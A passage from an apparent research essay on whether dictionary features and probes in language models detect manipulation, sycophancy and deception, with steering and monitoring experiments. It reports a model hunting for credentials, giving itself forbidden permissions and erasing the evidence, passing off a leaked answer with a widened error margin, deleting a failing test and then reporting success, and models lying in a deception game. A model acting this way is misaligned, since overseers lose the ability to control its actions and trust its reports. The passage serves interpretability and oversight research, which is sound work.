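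The difference in wording may come from the prompts' other instructions rather than from dishonesty. Several of the manipulative prompts asked the model to be convincing or to imitate a person, while the truthful prompt asked only for a hint, an answer and a justification. Wilczyński and colleagues suspect that this explains why the truthful hints contained no self-references or words expressing certainty. One of their manipulative prompts was nearly identical to the truthful one but asked for a false hint. Comparing just those two prompts would come closer to isolating the effect of falsehood, though there are only 20 hints from each.

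The sample is also small in another way, since three annotators judged that only 44 of the 120 attempts did what the prompt asked. Wilczyński and colleagues call their results preliminary. "Manipulative" here essentially means "arguing for a wrong answer", so the experiment doesn't cover someone who uses unfair means to argue for a right one.

Topic can confound a probe, just as style can. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examines how models persuade in everyday conversations without being asked to. Logical appeals were the most common technique in conversations about marketing, politics and simple explanations. They were much rarer in those about mental health, where the models relied more on emotion and on praise or encouragement. If a dataset took its manipulative examples from emotional support and its honest ones from politics, a probe could succeed by detecting the topic instead of manipulation.

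Even when texts are carefully matched, the labeller's opinions may affect the labels. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which models argued for assigned positions and a judge scored how manipulative they were. The scores were higher when a model argued against the position it takes when asked directly. Perhaps models argue more honestly for things they already accept, or have less need to manipulate when the facts are on their side. But the judge may have agreed with the models' usual positions and treated arguments for the other side as manipulative. A probe trained on such scores might learn to detect claims the model disputes.

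### Disagreement about the labels

These confounds would be easier to remove if everyone agreed on which texts are manipulative. Jones and Bergen argue that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as an example. Suppose an estate agent truthfully praises a flat's new kitchen but doesn't mention the noisy road outside. In the agent's defence, buyers expect a sales pitch and can visit the street themselves. A critic could reply that the agent praised the kitchen to stop the buyer from thinking about the road.

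Researchers treat one-sided facts differently. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the baseline group read information cards that deliberately favoured one side, instead of talking to a model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) follows Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation, but its version includes withholding information in a way that undermines an informed decision. A probe trained on the cards as examples of fair influence might not flag the estate agent, while one trained on the broader definition might.

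Graphic health warnings are another disputed case. Many countries require photographs of diseased lungs or mouths on cigarette packets. If manipulation means bypassing reason, these pictures look manipulative, because disgust can stop someone from smoking without their weighing the risks. If manipulation means trickery, an accurate picture looks legitimate, since fear is a fitting response to a real danger. A defender might add that smokers know the statistics but don't take them seriously, so the picture helps them reason better. And if manipulation has to be hidden, a large photograph on the front of a packet would be hard to count as manipulation.

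Some definitions depend mainly on whether the influencer hides a goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective they don't know about. In its experiment, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Participants whose screens disclosed the model's tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs toward that objective 78% less than the others. Secrecy seems to have mattered a lot, but we can't tell whether the participants resisted the tactics or simply stopped trusting a biased adviser.

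A model with a hidden goal can also influence people without obvious tactics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models with covert incentives moved people toward harmful choices almost as effectively as models with explicit psychological strategies. A feature that responds to tactics such as guilt or false urgency might miss the models with only covert incentives.

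The disagreement makes it hard to write a complete test set, but a partial one would still be useful. A researcher could begin with cases that nearly every theory classifies the same way and check whether the model's activations separate the manipulative ones from the legitimate ones. The researcher could then test disputed cases, such as selectively presented facts, to see whether they fall near one group, near the other or somewhere between. Jones and Bergen suggest that how well the distinction holds up may be an empirical question.

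This reply seems right, but it makes a good test harder to build. The clearest cases of manipulation tend to differ from honest argument in almost every way. A romance fraud and a chemistry lecture are easy to label, for example, but they share little else. The more closely a researcher matches the two texts, the harder they are to label. A good test needs closely matched examples that are still clear, and people will probably have to write them for the purpose.

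### A two-by-two test

Goals and means are easy to confuse because bad goals and covert means often go together. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from any harm in the outcome. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly separates how goal-directed a deception is from its mechanism, which can be fabrication, omission or a misleading use of language. A test can separate goals from means by pairing each of two kinds of goal with each of two kinds of means.

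Suppose a researcher uses four stories in which someone wants Ana to take a week's holiday. In the honest versions, a friend wants her to rest. In the dishonest versions, a neighbour plans to burgle her flat while she is away. In the open versions, the person shows her an advertisement and recommends a trip to Madeira. In the covert versions, the person arranges for two colleagues who love Madeira to praise it within her hearing, as if by chance. All four stories end with the same true sentence, "Flights to Madeira are half price this week", and the researcher measures a feature's average activation on that sentence.

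These invented activations show what different features might do:

| What the feature represents | Honest goal, open means | Honest goal, covert means | Dishonest goal, open means | Dishonest goal, covert means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (holidays) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bad intent | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulative means | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Bad intent and covert means together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Either bad intent or covert means | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

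Three numbers summarise each row. Let $a_{HO}$ be the activation for an honest goal with open means, $a_{HC}$ for an honest goal with covert means, and $a_{DO}$ and $a_{DC}$ for a dishonest goal with open and covert means. The effect of the goal, the effect of the means and the interaction between them are:

$$G = \frac{a_{DO}+a_{DC}}{2} - \frac{a_{HO}+a_{HC}}{2}$$

$$M = \frac{a_{HC}+a_{DC}}{2} - \frac{a_{HO}+a_{DO}}{2}$$

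$$I = (a_{DC}-a_{DO}) - (a_{HC}-a_{HO})$$

A topic feature gives zero for $G$, $M$ and $I$. The bad-intent feature gives $G = 4$ and zero for the other two, and the manipulative-means feature gives $M = 4$ and zero for the other two. The features in the last two rows both give $G = 2$ and $M = 2$, but $I$ is 4 when the feature needs both conditions and −4 when either is enough.

Many datasets compare only honest argument with manipulation for bad ends, which are the first and last columns. Those columns differ by 5 − 1 = 4 in every row except the topic row, so a researcher with only this comparison couldn't tell a feature for manipulative means from one for bad intent.

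Something similar has already happened with probes for truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recounts a finding from 2024 that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements also contains a component that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. With invented numbers, let the first coordinate represent truth and the second represent this unwanted component:

- true affirmative statements: (1, 1)
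- false affirmative statements: (−1, −1)
- true negated statements: (1, −1)
- false negated statements: (−1, 1)

The difference between true and false affirmative statements is (2, 2). This direction gives a true negated statement a score of 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and a false one the same score, so it doesn't separate them. Averaging over all four groups (true and false, affirmative and negated) gives a difference of (2, 0), which depends only on truth. A manipulation direction learned only from examples of people with bad aims could fail in the same way when a well-meaning friend uses covert means.

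Real features would be messier than the rows in the table. For example, activations of 2, 4, 3 and 7 would give $G = 2$, $M = 3$ and $I = 2$. Such a feature responds to covert means whatever the goal, but more strongly when the goal is bad. It would be evidence of some separation, but not of a feature specific to manipulation.

The topic row needs another control, because a general persuasion feature would also be equally active in all four stories. A fifth text could report the fares on a travel page without anyone trying to influence Ana. A topic feature would still fire on this text, but a persuasion feature would be less active. Sonnet's influence feature might behave like the persuasion feature, if it fires on these stories at all.

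The burglar who openly shows Ana the advertisement gives her true reasons that she can check, so he arguably hasn't manipulated her if manipulation means bypassing reason. On Smith and colleagues' definition he has, because he hides his objective. The first definition predicts the pattern for manipulative means, and the second is closer to the pattern for either condition. The test could therefore show which definition a model's representation resembles, but not which definition is correct.

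Even these stories don't fully control for truth. Every spoken claim is true, but the staged praise gives Ana the false impression that her colleagues brought up Madeira by chance. This may be unavoidable, because hiding an influence usually means letting someone believe it isn't there.

One set of four stories would also prove little, since a feature might respond only to the word "arranges". *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which studies how models represent what a speaker means, has a better design. Its examples are closely matched in wording, and the researchers test each probe on a phrasing left out of its training data. They also compare each probe with a classifier that only counts words. If word counts separated covert from open influence as well as the model's activations did, the result would not be evidence that the model represents manipulation.

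No study published in 2026 or earlier appears to have run such a test for manipulation, with either probes or dictionary features. Zaman and colleagues came closest, but they measured models' behavior, not their activations. They varied instructions, incentives and task difficulty across six environments, including a debate and a sales conversation, producing 13,590 scenarios.

The study found that a model's tendency to manipulate in one setting barely predicted its tendency in another. The average correlation across the first five environments was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means that the models rank in the same order in two settings and −1 means that the order is reversed. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in the sales conversations.

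With only six models, these rankings are noisy, and the environments also used different measures. The sales measure counted misleading or false answers, whereas the debate measure tracked how far a model moved a jury toward a false claim, which depends partly on how well the model argues. Models could still have a common representation of manipulation that they use more in some settings than in others. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the two-by-two test on several subjects and check whether a direction found with holiday advice also works on a sales pitch.

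## What does amplifying or suppressing a feature prove?

Comparing activations on matched texts can show what a feature responds to, but testing what it does requires steering, which means amplifying or suppressing the feature. If the output changes as expected from the feature's label, the feature's direction can cause the labelled behaviour. This evidence is limited because steering usually works only at strengths far above the feature's activations in ordinary text, and the same feature can have opposite effects at different strengths.

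### What a clamp does to an activation

When Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature, they change only its strength in the reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and add the leftover error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, back unchanged. If $c$ is the fixed value, the whole procedure amounts to a single addition at each token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

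Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. Because the error goes back in, a poor reconstruction doesn't damage the model by itself.

By the same formula, clamping pushes different tokens by different amounts. With $c = 3$, a token on which the feature is off is pushed by +3 along the direction, while one on which it already has strength 5 is pushed by −2. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) avoids this by adding the same multiple of the direction in every context. The differences also mostly stop mattering when the feature is clamped to 10 times its observed maximum, since hardly any token would naturally reach that strength.

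Clamping a feature to zero removes its contribution. Researchers also clamp features to negative values, which the encoder never produces. It isn't obvious what the opposite of "scam email" would be, so results from negative clamps need careful interpretation.

### Why the clamp has to be so strong

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond their observed range to get an interesting effect, probably because related features normally fire together. Suppose a real scam email activates features for urgency, money and secrecy at their maximum strength of 3 each, and the model starts writing like a scammer when the total reaches 9. Clamping urgency alone to 3 would not be enough. It would have to go to 9, and the later layers would then receive an activation that no real email produces, with extreme urgency but no request for money and no secrecy.

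A strong clamp therefore tests only whether a direction can produce a behaviour. Sonnet wrote the scam email with a feature at 10 times its maximum, so the email isn't evidence that the feature produces scams at its usual strength. To test that, researchers would need cases where the model already shows the behaviour and the feature fires naturally. If Sonnet flattered a user without steering but stopped when researchers set the praise feature to zero, the feature was probably contributing to the flattery.

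How strongly a feature fires is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. Templeton and colleagues measured both on two prompts and found a correlation of only about 0.12. Using the model's gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to the output predicted the effect of removal much better, with a correlation of about 0.81.

Their experiments on a feature for errors in code provide more convincing evidence. When they clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum on correct code, Sonnet invented an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, Sonnet predicted what the code would have printed without the bug. The label predicts both of these opposite effects. The published experiments on the scam email and sycophantic praise features only test amplification.

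A feature's failure to steer a model also proves little. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 had no effect even at the strongest setting tested.

Some features also seem better at responding to a concept than at producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features by how well their effect on the model's next word matches the words they are expected to promote. Discarding low-scoring features made steering more successful. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering it. A feature could therefore respond reliably to phishing but have little effect when amplified.

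### Are features better than simple steering vectors?

There would be less reason to train a huge dictionary if a few examples gave an equally good steering direction. Templeton and colleagues compared features with simple vectors made from examples on seven concepts. The simple vectors matched the features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The features steered usefully in all seven cases because the researchers had chosen only concepts where feature steering worked. A fair comparison would also include concepts where it failed.

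A vector built from one or two texts contains every accidental difference between them and the contrasting texts, as well as the intended one. This could explain why the sycophancy vector failed while the agreement vector worked, and Templeton and colleagues concede that more examples might close the gap. The different results therefore don't establish that these behaviours have separate directions, though later evidence suggests that they do.

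Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of dictionary features, and gave the simpler methods 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. The steered models then followed ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

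$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. If a user asked for a soup recipe and got a fluent scam email instead, the reply would score 0 however well it expressed the concept.

On average, difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239 and dictionary features 0.165. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Picking the feature that best classified the examples, rather than the one with the right label, didn't help (0.157). With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

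Poor labels may explain part of this result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they used tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the features they selected steered about as well as a light form of fine-tuning had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

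Easier concepts probably account for some of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches, and topics like baseball are very different from manipulation. Their work shows that well-chosen features can have the effects their labels describe, but it doesn't show that a typical label is right. They think steering is more useful for checking labels than for controlling models in everyday use, and describe steering as "*controlled* damage".

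### Refining a sycophancy vector

For sycophancy, the best approach so far may be to combine the two methods. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer. They then used a dictionary to see what the vector contained.

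It was mostly noise. Of the 108 features that were more active on the sycophantic answers, a language model reading the labels judged only 8 to be relevant. Wang and colleagues subtracted a weighted average of the other 100. They also searched the dictionary for labels similar to those of the relevant features, and added 12 features that the examples had missed:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \alpha_1\,\mathbf{v} - \alpha_2\,\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{noise}} + \alpha_3\,\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{useful}}$$

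Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the original vector, $\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is the weighted average of the irrelevant features, $\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{useful}}$ is the average of the added features, and the three $\alpha$ values are strengths tuned for each behaviour.

On 50 open-ended questions, the model gave sycophantic answers 2% of the time without steering, 20% with the original steering vector and 34% with the refined one. Subtracting the noise without adding features gave 24%, and adding features without subtracting the noise gave 30%. The difference between 20% and 34% is only seven questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but refinement also helped with the other four behaviours tested.

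With just 10 pairs of answers, the refined vector did as well as an unrefined vector built from 1,000. This supports the caveat that more examples would improve simple vectors, and suggests that a dictionary can replace many of those examples. The refined vector drew on about 20 relevant features, so it is doubtful that any single one is *the* sycophancy feature. Another method, which chose dictionary features by their activations without checking their meaning, reached only 4%.

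### When amplifying a bad feature prevents the bad action

Anthropic found that amplifying a feature for a bad action often makes the action less likely, the opposite of what we would expect. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but it lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model said so, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

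In a dose-response test, Anthropic reran the model from this session many times while steering with that feature at a range of negative and positive strengths. At each strength, it measured how often the model kept searching for credentials and how often it refused to continue.

Steering away from the feature reduced the hunting, and the model tried to do its job by ordinary means. Steering toward it also reduced the hunting, but the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. The suppression appeared at strengths well below those at which the model's output began to break down, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

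Anthropic believes that these features represent both a bad action and a negative judgement of it, so a little amplification introduces the idea of the action, while a lot triggers guilt or refusal. In support of this, the 10 emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity is weak (a cosine of 0.13 for those three), though random directions in a space this large would usually be closer to 0.

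A scam feature might work the same way. These invented figures show how it could respond when a user asks for an email requesting money:

| Steering strength | Writes a scam | Refuses | Writes an honest email |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 2% | 95% | 3% |

A researcher who tried only a strength of 1 would conclude that the feature promotes scams, while one who tried only 3 would conclude that it prevents them. Counting only scams would also make strengths of −2 and 3 look equivalent, although the model writes honest emails at −2 and refuses at 3.

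Sonnet wrote an email instead of refusing when its scam email feature was set to 10 times its maximum activation. Perhaps the feature represents little disapproval of scams, since its label refers to the contents of scam emails rather than to warnings about them. The feature may also have a different effect at other strengths, or on a request that openly mentions fraud.

Similarly, a model might use the sycophantic praise feature both to produce flattery and to notice that a draft reply is too flattering, since "sycophantic" is a criticism. If so, suppressing the feature could increase flattery because the model would be less likely to notice it. Nobody appears to have tested this for flattery, but Anthropic reports that in some contexts, features for bad actions held Claude Mythos Preview back from those actions by making the wrongdoing more salient.

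A better experiment would amplify and suppress the feature at several strengths and on many prompts. It would count flattery, refusals and open criticism of flattery separately. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment after further training, because Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed between versions of the model.

### The cost to other abilities

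Steering can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the feature's label. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at the features that fired when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals when amplified. The clamp values here are raw strengths, not multiples of the feature's maximum:

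| Measure | No steering | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

An increase in refusals of safe requests is unsurprising. The loss of knowledge and mathematical ability is more troubling, because the model didn't refuse any of the test questions. The stronger clamp left its MMLU score not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing on four-option questions. A written instruction to consider safety increased refusals of unsafe requests less than clamping did, but it reduced ability almost not at all.

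This is one feature in one small model, and others may steer more cleanly. Duan studied 300 features in each of four models, measuring how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts and how much it disturbed other features. Duan could partly predict both without steering, from properties such as how many other features point in similar directions. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to steer cleanly did better on both measures. In Pythia-70M they did reliably better only on consistency, in Llama 3.1 8B only on disturbance to other features, and in Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so researchers would have to check a scam or flattery feature in its own model.

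These side effects suggest another explanation for the roses experiment, in which Sonnet stopped correcting a user's false claim. The clamp may have made Sonnet more sycophantic, or just worse at recalling facts, as happened with Phi-3 Mini. Asking the steered model factual questions that don't invite flattery would help distinguish the two. If it still answered correctly, the missing correction would be better evidence of sycophancy.

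## Do the features respond when the model itself manipulates?

Steering shows how a feature can change a model's output, but not whether the feature is active when an unsteered model misleads someone. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. In early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model was hiding what it had done. But in a game that rewards lying, features labelled as deception mostly did not activate in one open model, and adjusting such features didn't stop another from lying. Nobody appears to have measured these features while a model manipulated a user in ordinary conversation.

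### Describing a trick and carrying one out

A feature that fires on descriptions of fraud may not fire on text written to defraud someone. A newspaper article about a rental fraud calls it a swindle, while the fake landlord's message says only that several people have viewed the flat and that a small deposit will hold it until Monday.

Suppose a model writes the landlord's message and has the information that there is no flat. If that information shapes the message, the activations must carry it, but not necessarily in the direction that newspaper articles about scams activate. The model may also not represent its own behaviour as manipulation. A call-centre worker can read out a high-pressure script without thinking of it as manipulation, and a model whose training rewarded praise might flatter people out of something like habit. In that case, we would not expect a feature for the concept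 of flattery to fire.

Results also depend on which tokens and layers researchers examine. The computation that produces a lie could happen before the first word of the reply, or in a layer that the dictionary doesn't cover.

A fraud feature may also fire during the model's own turn for an innocent reason, such as when the model warns a user about phishing, so researchers need to know what the model was doing when the feature fired.

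### How Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used dictionary features to search for signs of misbehaviour on a large scale. The dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for a list of concepts, and Anthropic used the pairs to find matching features. The concepts included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task). The researchers also added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

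They then sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each feature, they took its highest activation anywhere in the transcript and compared it with a set of calibration transcripts. They flagged the transcript if

$$\max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > q_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation on token $t$ and $q_i$ is the 99th percentile of feature $i$'s highest activations in the calibration set. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. It discarded clusters where the feature fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. The researchers filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst clusters themselves.

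The discarding step separates describing a trick from carrying one out. A language model had to read the transcripts to make this distinction, which shows that the features alone don't reliably separate the two.

A flag therefore means little until someone has read the transcript. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about 1% of them even if the model did nothing wrong. Longer transcripts also have more chances to cross the threshold. If a feature crosses it by chance on one token in 100,000, independently of the other tokens, a transcript of $n$ tokens gets a flag with probability $1-(1-0.00001)^n$. That is about 1% for 1,000 tokens and 18% for 20,000. Anthropic doesn't report any correction for length.

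A feature's highest activation is a good measure for sudden events, such as a decision to hide a file, but it works less well for flattery. A model that is slightly too complimentary in every reply might never produce a peak, although the feature's average activation over the conversation would be high.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found through the monitoring, but never trained the model directly on the feature activations. This is a sensible precaution, since training a model to suppress a deception feature might teach it to deceive without activating the feature.

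### What the "strategic manipulation" feature responded to

In one flagged episode, the model searched a computer's files for information about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. The "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the search. *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the system card, gives the feature's number as 2527250.

In this episode, the model was looking for files and had not yet used them to mislead anyone, so the label doesn't fit if "manipulate" means influencing a person. Perhaps the feature represents gaming a system, whether that is a person, a rulebook or a scoring program. English uses "manipulate" for all of these, and a language model that writes labels could easily have used the word in its broader sense. Alternatively, the model may have treated the grader as someone to outwit, which would make the label more accurate.

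The same label appears in two rarer cases, in which earlier versions of the model covered up something they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and arranged for the evidence to disappear afterwards. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired while it prepared the change, and features for strategic manipulation fired as it ran the clean-up.

In the other case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in database records that it had instructions not to read. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight", in its own words. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at that point.

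This second cover-up is the closest of the three episodes to manipulating a person, because anyone who relied on the answer would have believed it came from honest analysis. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that accidentally exposed the answer. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active later in the same transcript, only once the answer had appeared.

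However, the model had written out its concern about looking suspicious, so the features may have responded to those words, which anyone reading the reasoning would also have noticed. The clean-up case is more informative because the features fired even though the model had written a comment giving an innocent reason for the deletion. But the model had earlier called its own plan "sneaky", which may have influenced the later activations.

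Anthropic doesn't report steering with the "strategic manipulation" feature in any of these episodes, so we can't tell whether it contributed to the behaviour or only accompanied it. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Anthropic also doesn't report emotion vectors and dictionary features together for the episodes that matter most for alignment. Amplifying desperation made an earlier Claude model blackmail people more often, so it would be useful to know whether something similar preceded the cover-ups.

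### A grader with no matching feature

Another training episode shows what a dictionary can miss. The model had to fix software so that five failing tests would pass, without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file. It later reported success without mentioning the deletion.

Anthropic examined this episode with an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe individual activations in words. The descriptions included "grading will check this" and a worry about losing marks for deleting tests. They referred to a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its output.

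The dictionary captured only part of this. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking fired during the deletion, and others suggested that the model represented its action as possibly illegal or harmful. But Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its descriptions were so consistent, and suspects that the dictionary was too limited, perhaps too small to have learned the feature.

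That is plausible. If dictionary entries are numbered in order, the dictionary containing feature 2527250 has at least 2.5 million features, but Templeton and colleagues thought that even their 34-million-feature dictionary covered only a small fraction of what an earlier model represents. There is also some evidence that a different dictionary can do better. According to the blog rentierdigital.xyz, Anthropic's system card for the later model Claude Opus 4.8 says that sparse-autoencoder features were used to detect reasoning about grading.

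The verbalizer could also be partly wrong. Anthropic warns that it can invent details. The task instructions said that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer might have picked up that context and mentioned a grader even if the model wasn't thinking about one at that moment. Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

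In the same way, a model could represent a user's gullibility and use it without the dictionary containing any feature for it.

### Deception features in a game of lying

Anthropic mostly started from strong activations and looked at what the model was doing. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead set up a situation in which models would lie, then checked the features.

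The game is based on the party game Secret Hitler. Five players are secretly divided into two factions, and one faction wins if the other players elect its Fascist Leader president. The model plays the Fascist Leader and receives a prewritten record of five rounds and part of a sixth. It is the leading candidate, and two players demand to know its faction. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The model then writes its speech, having been told to play ruthlessly to win.

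All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once. The rates are rough because each model had between 2 and 30 trials. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials, while models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial. Six models also played a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties, and all six lied at least once.

To look inside a model, the researchers used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", and compared the features they found with transcripts of the lies:

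| Feature | Label | Response during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

They give no rates for these responses. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", but it isn't clear whether they fired or only turned up in the search. The labelled features were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, hid an insider trade from its managers. But GPT-4 wrote those lies, so the transcripts test whether Gemma recognises deception in text it reads.

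The steering experiments used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a dictionary from the company Goodfire. The researchers adjusted more than 100 features on a scale from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1, the maximum. The model, whose secret role was leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. It lied whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Adjusting features about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool itself seems to have worked.

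There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Maximising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. It's odd that the only feature able to produce lies had a label describing the victims, and that one of the few to produce confessions had a label describing grammar.

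### The insider-trading results

DeLeeuw and colleagues got clearer patterns from a second task. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They then compared the cases where it made the trade with those where it refused, using the full set of features and ignoring the labels. For each feature, they calculated the difference between its average activations in the two groups:

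$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{trade}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{refuse}}\,\right|$$

The two groups separated visibly in plots made with dictionaries for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that combined activations contain information about compliance that is missing from the labels.

The labels of the top features suggest a more ordinary explanation. In the smaller model, the labels were quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions and code for executing trades. A reply that places an order contains a quantity and a trade instruction, which a refusal usually lacks. These features may therefore detect the format of an order, which would be much the same for a legal trade.

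The comparison also separates making an illegal trade from declining to make it, which isn't really about deception. In the original study, the model lied later, when it reported to its managers. Plotting the features with the largest differences on the same prompts used to select them is also a problem, because it will always show some contrast. Each dictionary has about 65,000 features, so if one in 1,000 differed markedly between the groups by chance, 65 would. A test on prompts other than these 149, with legal trades as a control, would be more convincing.

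### Bad labels, scattered computation or the wrong test

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, which is probably part of the answer. A feature whose strongest examples are news reports about lying politicians would not obviously fire on "I am a Liberal". Searching by keyword makes the problem worse, because it finds features for text that mentions deception. Anthropic's use of contrasting pairs at least selects features by how they behave.

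They also suggest that lying might depend on many features at once. Suppose that five features each contribute 2 units towards a lie, and the model lies whenever the total exceeds 4. Removing any one feature leaves 8, so the model still lies. Removing three leaves 4, which prevents the lie. This would fit the occasional success with three features, but so would general damage that left the model unable to write a coherent speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise the related possibility that the features needed for lying are also needed for playing the game at all.

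A simpler explanation for the failed suppression in Llama is that the features were already at zero, so suppressing them changed nothing. The deception features were mostly silent in Gemma, and the corresponding ones may have been silent in Llama too. If so, the steering result adds little to the activation result. It would still rule out these features as the cause of the lies, but some other feature could be the cause.

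The test may also be unsuitable because the model is instructed to win a game in which everyone expects bluffing, and the players it addresses are invented. Bluffing in a game like poker isn't fraud, so a feature for real deception might correctly stay inactive. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction favours competition over honesty, so the results can't show how often models deceive people spontaneously.

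I don't think this excuses the features entirely, because models don't always keep games and reality apart.

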